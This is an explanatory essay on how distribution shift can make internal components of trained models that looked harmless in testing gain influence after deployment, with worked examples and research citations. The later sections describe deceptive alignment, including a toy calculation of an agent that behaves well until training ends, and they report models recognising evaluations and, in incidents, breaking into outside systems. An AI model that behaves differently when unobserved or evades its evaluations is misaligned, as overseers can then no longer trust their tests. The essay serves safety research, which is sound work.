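# How distribution shift can undo guarantees about a model's learned internal components

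## What a guarantee about an internal component says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network scores well on example inputs. Developers choose the examples, the scoring rule and the overall layout, but they do not write the steps the trained model uses to turn an input into an output. A trained model therefore contains working parts that nobody planned, and people discover them, if at all, by examining the model's internals after training.

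Some internal components push the model towards an undesirable output, but so weakly or so rarely that tests show almost no effect. A developer who finds such a component may reasonably leave it in place, since removing it takes work and may damage other abilities. That judgement holds for the inputs the developer tested, but the component may have more effect on other inputs the model receives after release.

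P is the training distribution, meaning the inputs and their frequencies on which developers trained the model and evaluated the component. Q is the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs the model receives in use and their frequencies, including inputs caused by its own earlier actions. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

### Parts that nobody designed

A component here is any identifiable part of a trained model's computation, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in a text to another), a direction in the space of the model's activations, a piece of the weights, or a learned subroutine. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next.

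Neurons and attention heads often don't match the separate jobs a model performs, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights instead. They took a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, and wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each built from two vectors, u and v. Given a layer's input activations a, a piece adds u(v·a) to the layer's output, so v determines which input direction the piece responds to and u determines the direction it adds to the output. They looked for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any given input.

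The formula shows that a component contributes nothing when the arriving activations are at right angles to v, because v·a is then zero. A rectified linear unit, a common type of neuron, also contributes nothing when its input is negative, because it outputs zero. The component still has all its weights, so it starts to contribute when another input produces activations for which v·a is not zero. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize older methods, which imitate a network's layers with simpler functions, for making it hard to predict how the model will compute on a distribution other than the one studied.

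### What removing a component measures

Researchers find out what a component does by ablation, which means removing its contribution while the model runs and comparing the output with the original. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablations, describes replacing a layer's output with zeros or with its outputs on other prompts (15 in its experiments). The resulting change in the model's output is the component's influence for that input, and its size depends partly on which replacement the researcher picks.

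A component's influence on the output depends on the input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds this into its definition of causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 assigned to each piece of the weights separately for every input. A piece is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can remove it, wholly or partly, alone or along with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Inferring a component's influence on one input from its influence on another requires a further assumption. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that ablation should do similar damage on similar inputs if the network's internal mechanisms generalise.

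Many components look expendable on average. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed a translation model's attention heads one at a time and measured how each removal changed the model's BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Most removals barely changed the score. Among the 48 heads in the first three layers of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, the largest drop was 0.53 points, and some removals raised the score.

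An average can hide a component that matters a great deal on some inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes one such component in Llama 2-7B, an open language model from Meta. The model relies strongly on one attention head in layer 16 to predict text from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code, and its predictions get worse when researchers set that head's output to zero. The same head is dormant on Wikipedia text, and *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that, in general, removing a head where it is dormant leaves the prediction error unchanged. An engineer who tested only on Wikipedia would therefore have concluded that the head was useless. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists other heads that contribute only in code, in non-English text or on specific topics. These heads do ordinary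 work, and prediction error is not a measure of harm, but a harmful component could likewise have no effect on the tested inputs and a large effect on others.

A component is harmless on a distribution P if its influence over a specified harmful output stays below a specified threshold on inputs drawn from P. This definition does not cover other inputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a broader definition. Its August 2026 risk report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" in a given context, and includes objectionable computations that could plausibly influence the output as well as those that do. By that standard, low measured influence on P is not enough to show that a component is harmless.

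### A refund component and four claims

In this invented example, a company runs a customer-service model that can grant refunds, but its rules require a check of the order first. Engineers find a component, C, that makes the model more likely to grant refunds without the check. They run 100,000 test conversations drawn from P, once with C and once with C removed, and compare the probability of an unchecked refund. The two probabilities never differ by more than 1 percentage point.

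Write I(x) for the size of that difference in conversation x. On the strength of the test the company might make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The average claim: over conversations drawn from P, the average of I(x) is small.
2. The probability claim: a conversation drawn from P has I(x) above 1 percentage point with probability at most δ, for some small number δ.
3. The region claim: I(x) is at most 1 percentage point for every input in a stated region (every message under a certain length, say), however rare the input.
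4. The deployment claim: C has no harmful influence at any moment while the model is in service.

The test most directly supports the probability claim. Suppose the true share of conversations above the threshold is δ. The chance of seeing none of them in 100,000 independent draws is (1 − δ)^100,000, which drops below 5 percent once δ passes roughly 0.00003. So the company can state with 95 percent confidence that at most about 3 in 100,000 conversations from P exceed the threshold. This holds only if the draws are independent and the company chose C before seeing them. If the engineers searched thousands of components and picked C because it stayed below the threshold on these same conversations, the figure is too optimistic.

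The average claim then follows almost directly. Even if C had an influence of 100 points in 3 conversations out of 100,000 and 1 point in all the rest, the average would be about 1.003 points. The reverse inference is weak. An average of 0.01 points could mean that C does nothing in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 and decides the outcome in the remaining one. Average scores like those in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* cannot rule that out.

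The test is almost worthless as evidence for the region claim. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of only 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if the region includes them all, the claim must hold for every one, and testing a hundred thousand samples cannot rule out an exception among the rest. The company would need a mathematical argument based on the model's weights. It would also need to choose the region carefully, because a proof about 20-token messages gives a stronger guarantee than the probability claim for those messages but doesn't cover a long complaint.

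The deployment claim does not follow from the test result even if the distribution stays the same. Over a million conversations from exactly the same P, the result is compatible with about 30 in which C's influence exceeds the threshold of one percentage point. Influence within the threshold can also add up. If C added a full point every time, a million conversations would bring 10,000 extra unchecked refunds. A company that cares about the total needs a bound on the total, because the test as described bounds only each conversation separately.

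### How conditions change

C's influence in a conversation depends on the conversation and on the weights of the model around C. Either can change after the test.

The mildest shift changes only how often each kind of conversation occurs. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 test conversations concerned cancelled concerts, and none of those 100 exceeded the threshold. A sample that small shows only that at most about 3 percent of concert conversations exceed it. This weak bound hardly matters while such conversations are rare. But if a promoter goes bankrupt and they become half of all traffic, the company's best bound on the share of all conversations that exceed the threshold rises to roughly 1.5 percent. That is some 500 times looser than before, although every kind of conversation is familiar and C is unchanged.

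Other inputs are of a kind the test didn't include, as when the company starts serving customers in Portuguese or lets them paste in spreadsheets. Evidence on whether similar tasks use the same components is mixed. It comes from studies of circuits, which are subsets of components that supposedly account for a particular behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers found a circuit on one variant of a task and tried it on another. In seven pairs of variants, each variant's circuit fell short on the other. Four of the seven involved a task in which the model must work out which of several people receives something, and replacing names with letters was enough to cause the failure in all three models the researchers tested. Arithmetic and sequence completion produced no such pair. A change that looks superficial can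 therefore make a model use different components, and nobody can tell from the task alone whether it will.

Developers cannot expect to close this gap by collecting more tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training, the later stage that shapes a language model's conduct, inevitably leaves a shift between training and deployment because it uses curated sets of tasks. They built models that mix several policies, each of which sets a behaviour for every type of task, and then trained the models further by reward. This selected the policies that received the most reward on the training tasks. The policies' behaviour outside those tasks did not affect the reward, so nothing in the training favoured correcting it. The team deliberately set up the failures, using shifts in task coverage and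 temporal context, so the work shows how such failures can arise, but not how often they do.

A model also changes its own inputs. If C once leads the model to approve an unchecked refund, and the customer posts the wording that worked, hundreds of others may paste it the next day. Q then depends on what C did earlier. A fixed test set can't contain those conversations, because they happen only after the model has acted.

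Further training changes the weights, so it can alter I(x) even for a conversation that stays word for word the same. This is not a shift between P and Q, but it also invalidates the test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, five attention heads that help to continue repeated patterns kept that role through 8,000 further training steps on a second corpus. However, the second corpus resembled the first, and the paper acknowledges that training on code or other languages, or for longer, might reveal drift that this test could not. The heads were also already active, so the result does not show whether an inactive component would stay inactive.

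### Where the worry comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early form of the concern in a 2018 post, *Open question*. He imagined searching for an algorithm that had predicted well in the past and then relying on it in the future. The search might turn up what he called a daemon, an algorithm with its own goals that predicts well, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. "Under different conditions", he wrote, it may stop predicting well and use its output to pursue those goals. Christiano was describing a whole algorithm, not a component of a network, and he said he did not know whether the problem was real. His main question was theoretical, about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon.

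A year later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They study learned optimizers, or "mesa-optimizers", which are trained models that themselves search among possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. That objective arises from training rather than being programmed. Training selects for good results on the training data, and several objectives can give the same results there. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn identical rewards in these mazes, and their behavior differs only when the doors are blue and other objects are red.

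Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem inside the network. But a search procedure that made up only part of a network would raise the same difficulty. The difficulty also does not depend on goals. The Llama head that is dormant on Wikipedia text raises it too, and as far as anyone knows, that head has no goals.

The 2019 paper lists shifts that developers can hardly remove, including running a system for longer than in training and giving it more memories. By 2026 this had become a practical problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Limited use of the model revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual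 use.

Incidents like these show that a model's behaviour changed, but do not by themselves identify the component responsible. The cause could be a component that was dormant in testing, an ordinary component processing unfamiliar inputs, or many components together. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during misconfigured security tests. For the most serious incident, it examined activations as well as transcripts. It found only weak evidence in the activations that the model's statements might not match its internal state, and a search through the training data found no definitive root cause.

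## How a component's influence can grow after deployment

Component C in the refund example stayed within its threshold of 1 percentage point in testing. Its influence can still grow after deployment, even if the weights stay the same. Six mechanisms can cause this, and the evidence for them ranges from experiments on trained models to arithmetic. Further training can cause some of the same changes.

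### A rare trigger becomes common

Suppose C responds only to internal case numbers in customers' messages, and raises the probability of an unchecked refund by 40 percentage points whenever one appears. Customers don't normally see case numbers, so only one conversation in a million contains one. A test of 100,000 conversations then has a 90 percent chance of including none, in which case C appears to have no effect. Later the company starts printing case numbers on its receipts, and 5 percent of customers quote them. C's average effect rises from 0.4 extra unchecked refunds per million conversations to 20,000.

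C responds to any given message as it did on the day of the test. Only the frequencies of the messages have changed. The company could notice this by logging how often C is active and comparing that rate with the rate in the test conversations. It would have jumped from one conversation in a million to one in twenty.

Trained models contain components whose influence can grow after deployment. For example, one attention head in Llama 2-7B works on computer code but not on Wikipedia text, so its influence would rise in any service whose users moved from encyclopedia questions to programming.

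### A proxy separates from the intended goal

A component can also keep responding to the same feature after what that feature indicates has changed. Suppose the company's old website showed customers their order number only after an agent had checked the order. A component that pushes towards a refund whenever it detects an order number then does what the company wants. After a redesign, customers see the number as soon as they pay. The component works as before, but it now leads to some refunds for orders that no agent has checked. The order number was a proxy, meaning that it matched the intended condition on P but was not the same thing.

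In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but was in a random accessible place during testing. The agents still crossed the test levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

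Each agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same proxy would have stopped there, but this one went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, and testing on levels with the coin at the end and a solid wall could not have revealed either proxy.

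A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, since even an agent that ignores coins runs into many of them. According to the paper, the 3.63-point difference could plausibly have come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

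Training can correct a proxy that differs only slightly from the goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in 55 percent of such levels. In training it then loses 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9 percent, of the available reward. If every level in deployment has a randomly placed coin, it loses 45 percent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of a level. In mazes, by contrast, when Langosco and colleagues placed the reward randomly within a region in one corner, their agents kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

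*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this kind of shift with two numbers. α is the share of training levels on which the proxy and the true goal diverge, and β is the share in deployment, with α smaller than β. The paper focuses mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the refund example, α is the share of test conversations with an order number but no completed check. The company can estimate α from the test set and β from live traffic, but only for proxies it has thought of. A growing gap between the two is a warning.

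Researchers have observed this mechanism in the behaviour of trained agents and, in CoinRun, also in the critic's output. The CoinRun experiments did not trace "move right" to particular neurons. In work on language models, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the CoinRun case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to illustrate how a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

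### A counterweight weakens

Two components with opposite effects can mask each other. This is easiest to show in logits, the scale on which many models add up evidence before converting it to a probability. A logit of z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z), so 0 means 50 percent and a large negative value means a probability near zero. Suppose the rest of the model gives an unchecked refund a logit of −6, C adds 5, and another component, a suppressor, subtracts 5. The total is −6, or about 0.25 percent. If the suppressor subtracts only 1 on some new kind of input, the total rises to −2, or about 12 percent.

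| | Probability with C | Probability with C removed | Influence of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor subtracts 5 | 0.25% (logit −6) | 0.002% (logit −11) | 0.25 points |
| Suppressor subtracts 1 | 11.9% (logit −2) | 0.09% (logit −7) | 11.8 points |

C adds 5 to the logit in both rows. Its effect stays below the one-point threshold in the first row because even a large increase in a very negative logit barely changes the probability. An engineer who measured the effect in logits would have seen the 5-unit increase from the start.

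That remedy fails if the suppressor responds to C itself. Suppose the suppressor subtracts 5 from the logit only when C is active. Removing C then also turns off the suppressor, so the logit stays at −6 and C's measured influence is zero on either scale. Ablation criteria that also remove other components can detect such a pair. In this example, removing the suppressor while keeping C would raise the probability to 26.9 percent.

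Some suppressors respond to other components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Some attention heads promote the right name, and later "negative heads" suppress it. The researchers replaced what two negative heads received from the promoting heads with activations from other prompts. This removed almost all of the negative heads' preference for attending to the right name over the other one, leaving average differences in attention of 0.08 and 0.0006. Their suppression of the name therefore depended on other heads promoting it. In a related model, one head's suppression also weakened after researchers removed the promoting heads, but its attention pattern was different.

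The researchers changed the signal on purpose in that experiment, so it shows that counterweights exist in trained models, but not that new inputs switch them off. To catch a weakening counterweight in deployment, the company would have to monitor the suppressor, because C's own activity stays constant.

### Normalization enlarges a small contribution

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, repeatedly rescale each vector of activations to about the same length. A component's effect on later layers therefore depends on the size of its contribution relative to the rest of the vector.

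Suppose C contributes a vector of length 1, and the rest of the model contributes a signal of length 10 at right angles to it. The combined vector has length √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces C's part to about 0.10. If the other signal shrinks to length 2, the combined length is √5, or about 2.24, and C's part is about 0.45 after rescaling. The next layer then receives more than four times as much of C's contribution, even though C's output hasn't changed.

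Suppose that, with everything else fixed, a later layer multiplies C's normalized part by 10 and adds the result to the logit for an unchecked refund, which is otherwise −6. When C appears with the strong signal, it raises the probability of an unchecked refund from 0.25 to 0.67 percent, which is within the threshold. With the weak signal, C raises the probability to 17.8 percent.

Such a shift could come from unfamiliar inputs that contain few of the features the model usually responds to strongly. A monitor that recorded only the length of C's contribution would read 1 in both cases. Dividing that length by the length of the whole vector at the point where the model rescales it would reveal the change. Inputs that produce stronger signals elsewhere would instead shrink C's share. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic of normalization, not from measurements of any particular model.

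### New evidence shifts weight between predictors

A model may contain several components that make different predictions, and rely most on those that have predicted well so far. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to update this reliance after each new observation is to multiply the odds between two components by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation.

Suppose C predicts that agents at this company skip the order check with probability 0.8, and a rival component gives a probability of 0.2. C starts at odds of 1 to 999, so it has 0.1 percent of the weight. A customer then pastes in transcripts of earlier conversations in which the agent skipped the check. Each transcript multiplies C's odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. C has 6 percent of the weight after three transcripts, about half after five, and over 98 percent after eight.

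At the start, removing C would have changed the combined predicted probability of another skipped check by 0.06 percentage points. After five transcripts, removing C would change that probability by about 30 points. No single observation was remarkable, and a test using conversations with only one or two transcripts would have found little. The company could check for this growth by measuring C's influence separately at each stage of a conversation.

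The mechanism is more worrying if C is a learned optimizer like Christiano's daemon. It could gain weight by making good predictions, then use that weight later to push a bad one. Requiring consensus among predictors before the model acts would limit this, because no single predictor could decide the outcome alone.

This too is a calculation, and whether a given network stores separate predictors and weighs them in this way has to be checked in that network. There is behavioural evidence of something similar. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which narrow examples in the prompt made a model misbehave broadly, with no change to its weights. That fits the Bayesian picture, but other mechanisms could produce the same result.

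### The component responds to signs of deployment

In the mechanisms above, C does not depend on whether the model is being tested. A component could instead respond to whether the model is being tested. Christiano's division of daemons into two kinds explains why this would make testing much harder.

Suppose training rewards X. An upstream daemon pursues something else, Y, and pursuing Y brings about X on the training distribution. Similarly, in the environment where humans evolved, people who sought tasty food and allies tended to leave more descendants. A downstream daemon pursues something that X helps it get, such as its own survival, so it produces X as a means to that end.

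Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but also much easier to deal with. Developers can test a wide range of situations to look for ones in which Y no longer brings about X. The CoinRun agents failed in a similar way, although Langosco and colleagues do not claim that these agents contained learned optimizers. Wider testing is less useful against a downstream daemon, which has a reason to behave well in every test it recognizes and wait for a chance its developers would miss. Christiano noted that people often describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. Without that change, he found it hard to be so pessimistic about wider testing.

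Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed the downstream case into an argument about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer behaves as its trainers want only to avoid being modified. They say this requires the optimizer to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

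In one toy example, an agent runs five times, twice in training and three times in deployment. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, its trainers modify it so that it always goes to A afterwards, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and then switches, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows these rules therefore does best by going to A until training ends.

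Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can remove every clue that training has ended. They list longer running times and extra memories as clues. A deployed model may also face attacks that never came up in training, see the result of a computation that nobody could do during training, such as the factors of a particular 617-digit number, or find better opportunities to act against its programmers. They also argue that an agent unable to tell training episodes from deployment could still gamble on acting against its programmers.

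In the toy example, suppose such an agent goes to B with the same probability p every time. Its expected number of visits to B is 1 + 2(1 − p)² − 3(1 − p)³. This is highest at p = 5/9, where the agent averages 1.13 visits, compared with 3 for an agent that can recognize deployment. It would also give itself away during training about 80 percent of the time. Hiding the difference between training and deployment therefore removes most of the gain from deception in this example, though it does not make good behaviour the best policy.

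The 2019 argument is theoretical, but one of its ingredients, evaluation awareness, can now be measured. This is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluation conversations from 333 transcripts of real use. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

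These scores depend partly on which model wrote the deployment transcript. That accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The scores also measure what a model can do when asked directly.

Li and colleagues report figures, published in 2025, on how often models show awareness of evaluation without being prompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its scheming runs. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Li and colleagues give no comparable percentage for OpenAI, but OpenAI describes a similar trend in o3 and newer models. Their reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, in alignment tests, capability tests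 and games. Such counts can miss awareness that a model does not put into words.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and found internal representations that separate evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer of every model it tested. Its deployment prompts came from a collection of real user chats, so the probes may partly have picked up differences of style, but a component could use those differences too. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing such directions in a model's activations changed safety-relevant behaviour.

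So trained models carry the signal, and changing it can change how they behave. These experiments do not confirm the hypothesis that a component could stay harmless in tests because it detects them, and then act in deployment. To look for such a component, a developer could give the model the same task in a realistic and an artificial environment and compare the component's activity. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected real coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, partly to separate the effects of task and environment. A model may still recognize some tasks as tests, however realistic the setting, because many of the dangers in question arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do.

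### Further training changes the balance

Companies often fine-tune a released model, training it further on a smaller dataset. The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing component is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which described a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured each direction's activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct, before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice, and picked 1,000 candidates from the directions whose activity had risen. They then steered the running model by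 adding each candidate to its activations or subtracting it from them.

The team found ten directions that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned versions when subtracted. In ordinary text, the strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Because the original model already responded to the feature, the researchers suggest that pre-training creates such personas and that bad fine-tuning data then amplifies them.

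The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when as little as 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Clear misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. It took only about 120 examples of secure code to bring a model misaligned by insecure code down to a score of 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, since they already knew what misconduct to look for and the fine-tuning was short.

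Counterweights also weakened in the same models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the directions whose activity had fallen most. Many of those that best restored good behaviour caused little misconduct when the researchers subtracted them from the original model, so they behaved like protections against misconduct rather than drivers of it. The direction that had fallen furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with incoherent answers also below 1 percent. The weakening came from changes to the models' weights, though, and not from a change in their inputs.

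Two 2026 studies extend the result to other models. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which produced misaligned answers in 17 to 35 percent of cases. Steering a single feature in an aligned version of one of these models, Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62 percent, while steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Across the models, however, the increase in a feature's activity did not predict how strongly it drove misaligned answers. A developer who ranks features by this increase may therefore monitor the wrong ones, and has to intervene on a feature to learn its influence.

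*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested more directly whether the structure exists beforehand. Before any bad fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing its activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

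Removing the structure from the weights afterwards was harder. Three kinds of edit failed to remove the disposition, and in the clearest test it re-formed almost entirely within the directions the edit had removed. Nadaf tested only one model, and the blocking that prevented broad misconduct also prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning does this. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents that strongly activated the harmful features did not reliably cause broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same content did produce clear changes. The fine-tuning method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) distinguishes amplification of a persona from erosion, a drift back towards the model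 as it was before alignment training. The two look the same in behaviour but change the activations differently, so a monitor that tracks only the persona direction could miss erosion.

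## Measuring a component's influence in training conditions and in shifted ones

To find out whether a shift increases C's influence, the refund company has to measure that influence the same way on familiar and altered conversations. It picks an output to watch, a way of removing C, a set of inputs and a number to summarize the results. Then it changes only the inputs and measures again. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, so the company should make them before it sees results.

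### The output and the summary

The measured output should be as close to the harm as possible, which here means the probability of an unchecked refund. General prediction error is a poor substitute because it barely changes when one kind of reply in thousands does. The company should also record the logit, because when the logit is very negative, a component can raise it a lot while barely changing the probability.

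A high percentile can miss rare large effects, just as an average can. If C raises the probability by 40 percentage points in one conversation out of 2,000 and does nothing in the others, the 99.9th percentile of its influence is zero. Only the maximum captures the effect, and a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 61 percent chance of containing no such case. Larger samples are more likely to contain one, so maxima are comparable only between samples of the same size.

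Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a published circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies which of two people receives something. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in logits, remains. The original study reported 87 percent. On single prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

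The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 2 and 0.4 in the ablated model. Dividing the ablated model's average difference by the full model's gives 59 percent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 50 and 400 percent, which average to 225 percent.

### What to put in the component's place

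Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling replaces it with the component's output on another input from such a set. Some researchers instead add random noise to the model's input and use the resulting activations.

Mean ablation and resampling remove only the information that varies across the reference set. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program, so they know what each connection does. The program computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection in the transformer carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. This connection looks dispensable under resampling, which leaves the position information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

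The same thing could happen with C. Suppose C adds 3 to the refund logit in every conversation in P, and the rest of the model contributes −6. Zeroing C lowers the probability of an unchecked refund from 4.7 to 0.25 percent. Replacing C's output with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 3. Zero ablation tests whether the model would grant fewer refunds without C, while mean ablation tests whether C's output depends on the conversation. A claim that C is harmless requires both ablations to show a small effect.

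When the engineers measure C's influence on a shifted test set, they should still take the replacement values from P. Suppose the company builds a test set in which every customer quotes a case number, and C raises the probability of a refund by 40 points each time. If the engineers replace C's output with its average on this new set, they replace it with the same output and measure no influence.

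Researchers have no standard method for measuring a component's influence. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. On the GPT-2 circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores, with a median well above 100 percent for the version that best matched the original hypothesis.

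Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain part of this disagreement by putting the replacement values on one scale. They compare a true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's two activations, Δ the activation on the false statement minus that on the true one, and v the value the researcher inserts while the model reads the true statement. The dose is

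λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the false statement. If the activations are 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m is 2, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, twice as far past neutral as a complete swap. If the activations are 3 and 2.8, setting it to zero gives a dose of −29. An experimenter who always sets the neuron to zero therefore disturbs the model by a different amount on every pair of statements, often without knowing it. Mean ablation is about neutral on average, but it can also give a very large dose when the two activations are close together.

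### When the removal itself disturbs the model

A dose of −29 puts the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. The standard objection to ablation is that this kind of state, rather than the loss of the component, may cause any change in the output.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, zero rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. They use four controls to test whether various methods can tell important rows from unimportant ones.

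The first control compares two removals of the same size. One run zeroed the 30 percent of rows in Llama-3.1-8B that a method called integrated gradients ranked lowest, and another zeroed the 30 percent it ranked highest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better models, was 98 after the first removal and about 1.4 million after the second. Any damage that is equally large in both removals cancels in the difference. The second control zeroed rows at random, which produced a gap near zero or below it.

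The remaining controls come from an experiment in which zeroing selected rows made chat models refuse requests involving hate and crime. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not. The edited models also stayed fluent and kept their accuracy on harmless requests, so the refusals were not caused by general damage to the models.

The equivalent for C is to remove randomly chosen components of similar size from the same layer. If removing C changes the refund probability by 0.8 points and a typical random removal changes it by 0.7, most of the measured effect is not specific to C.

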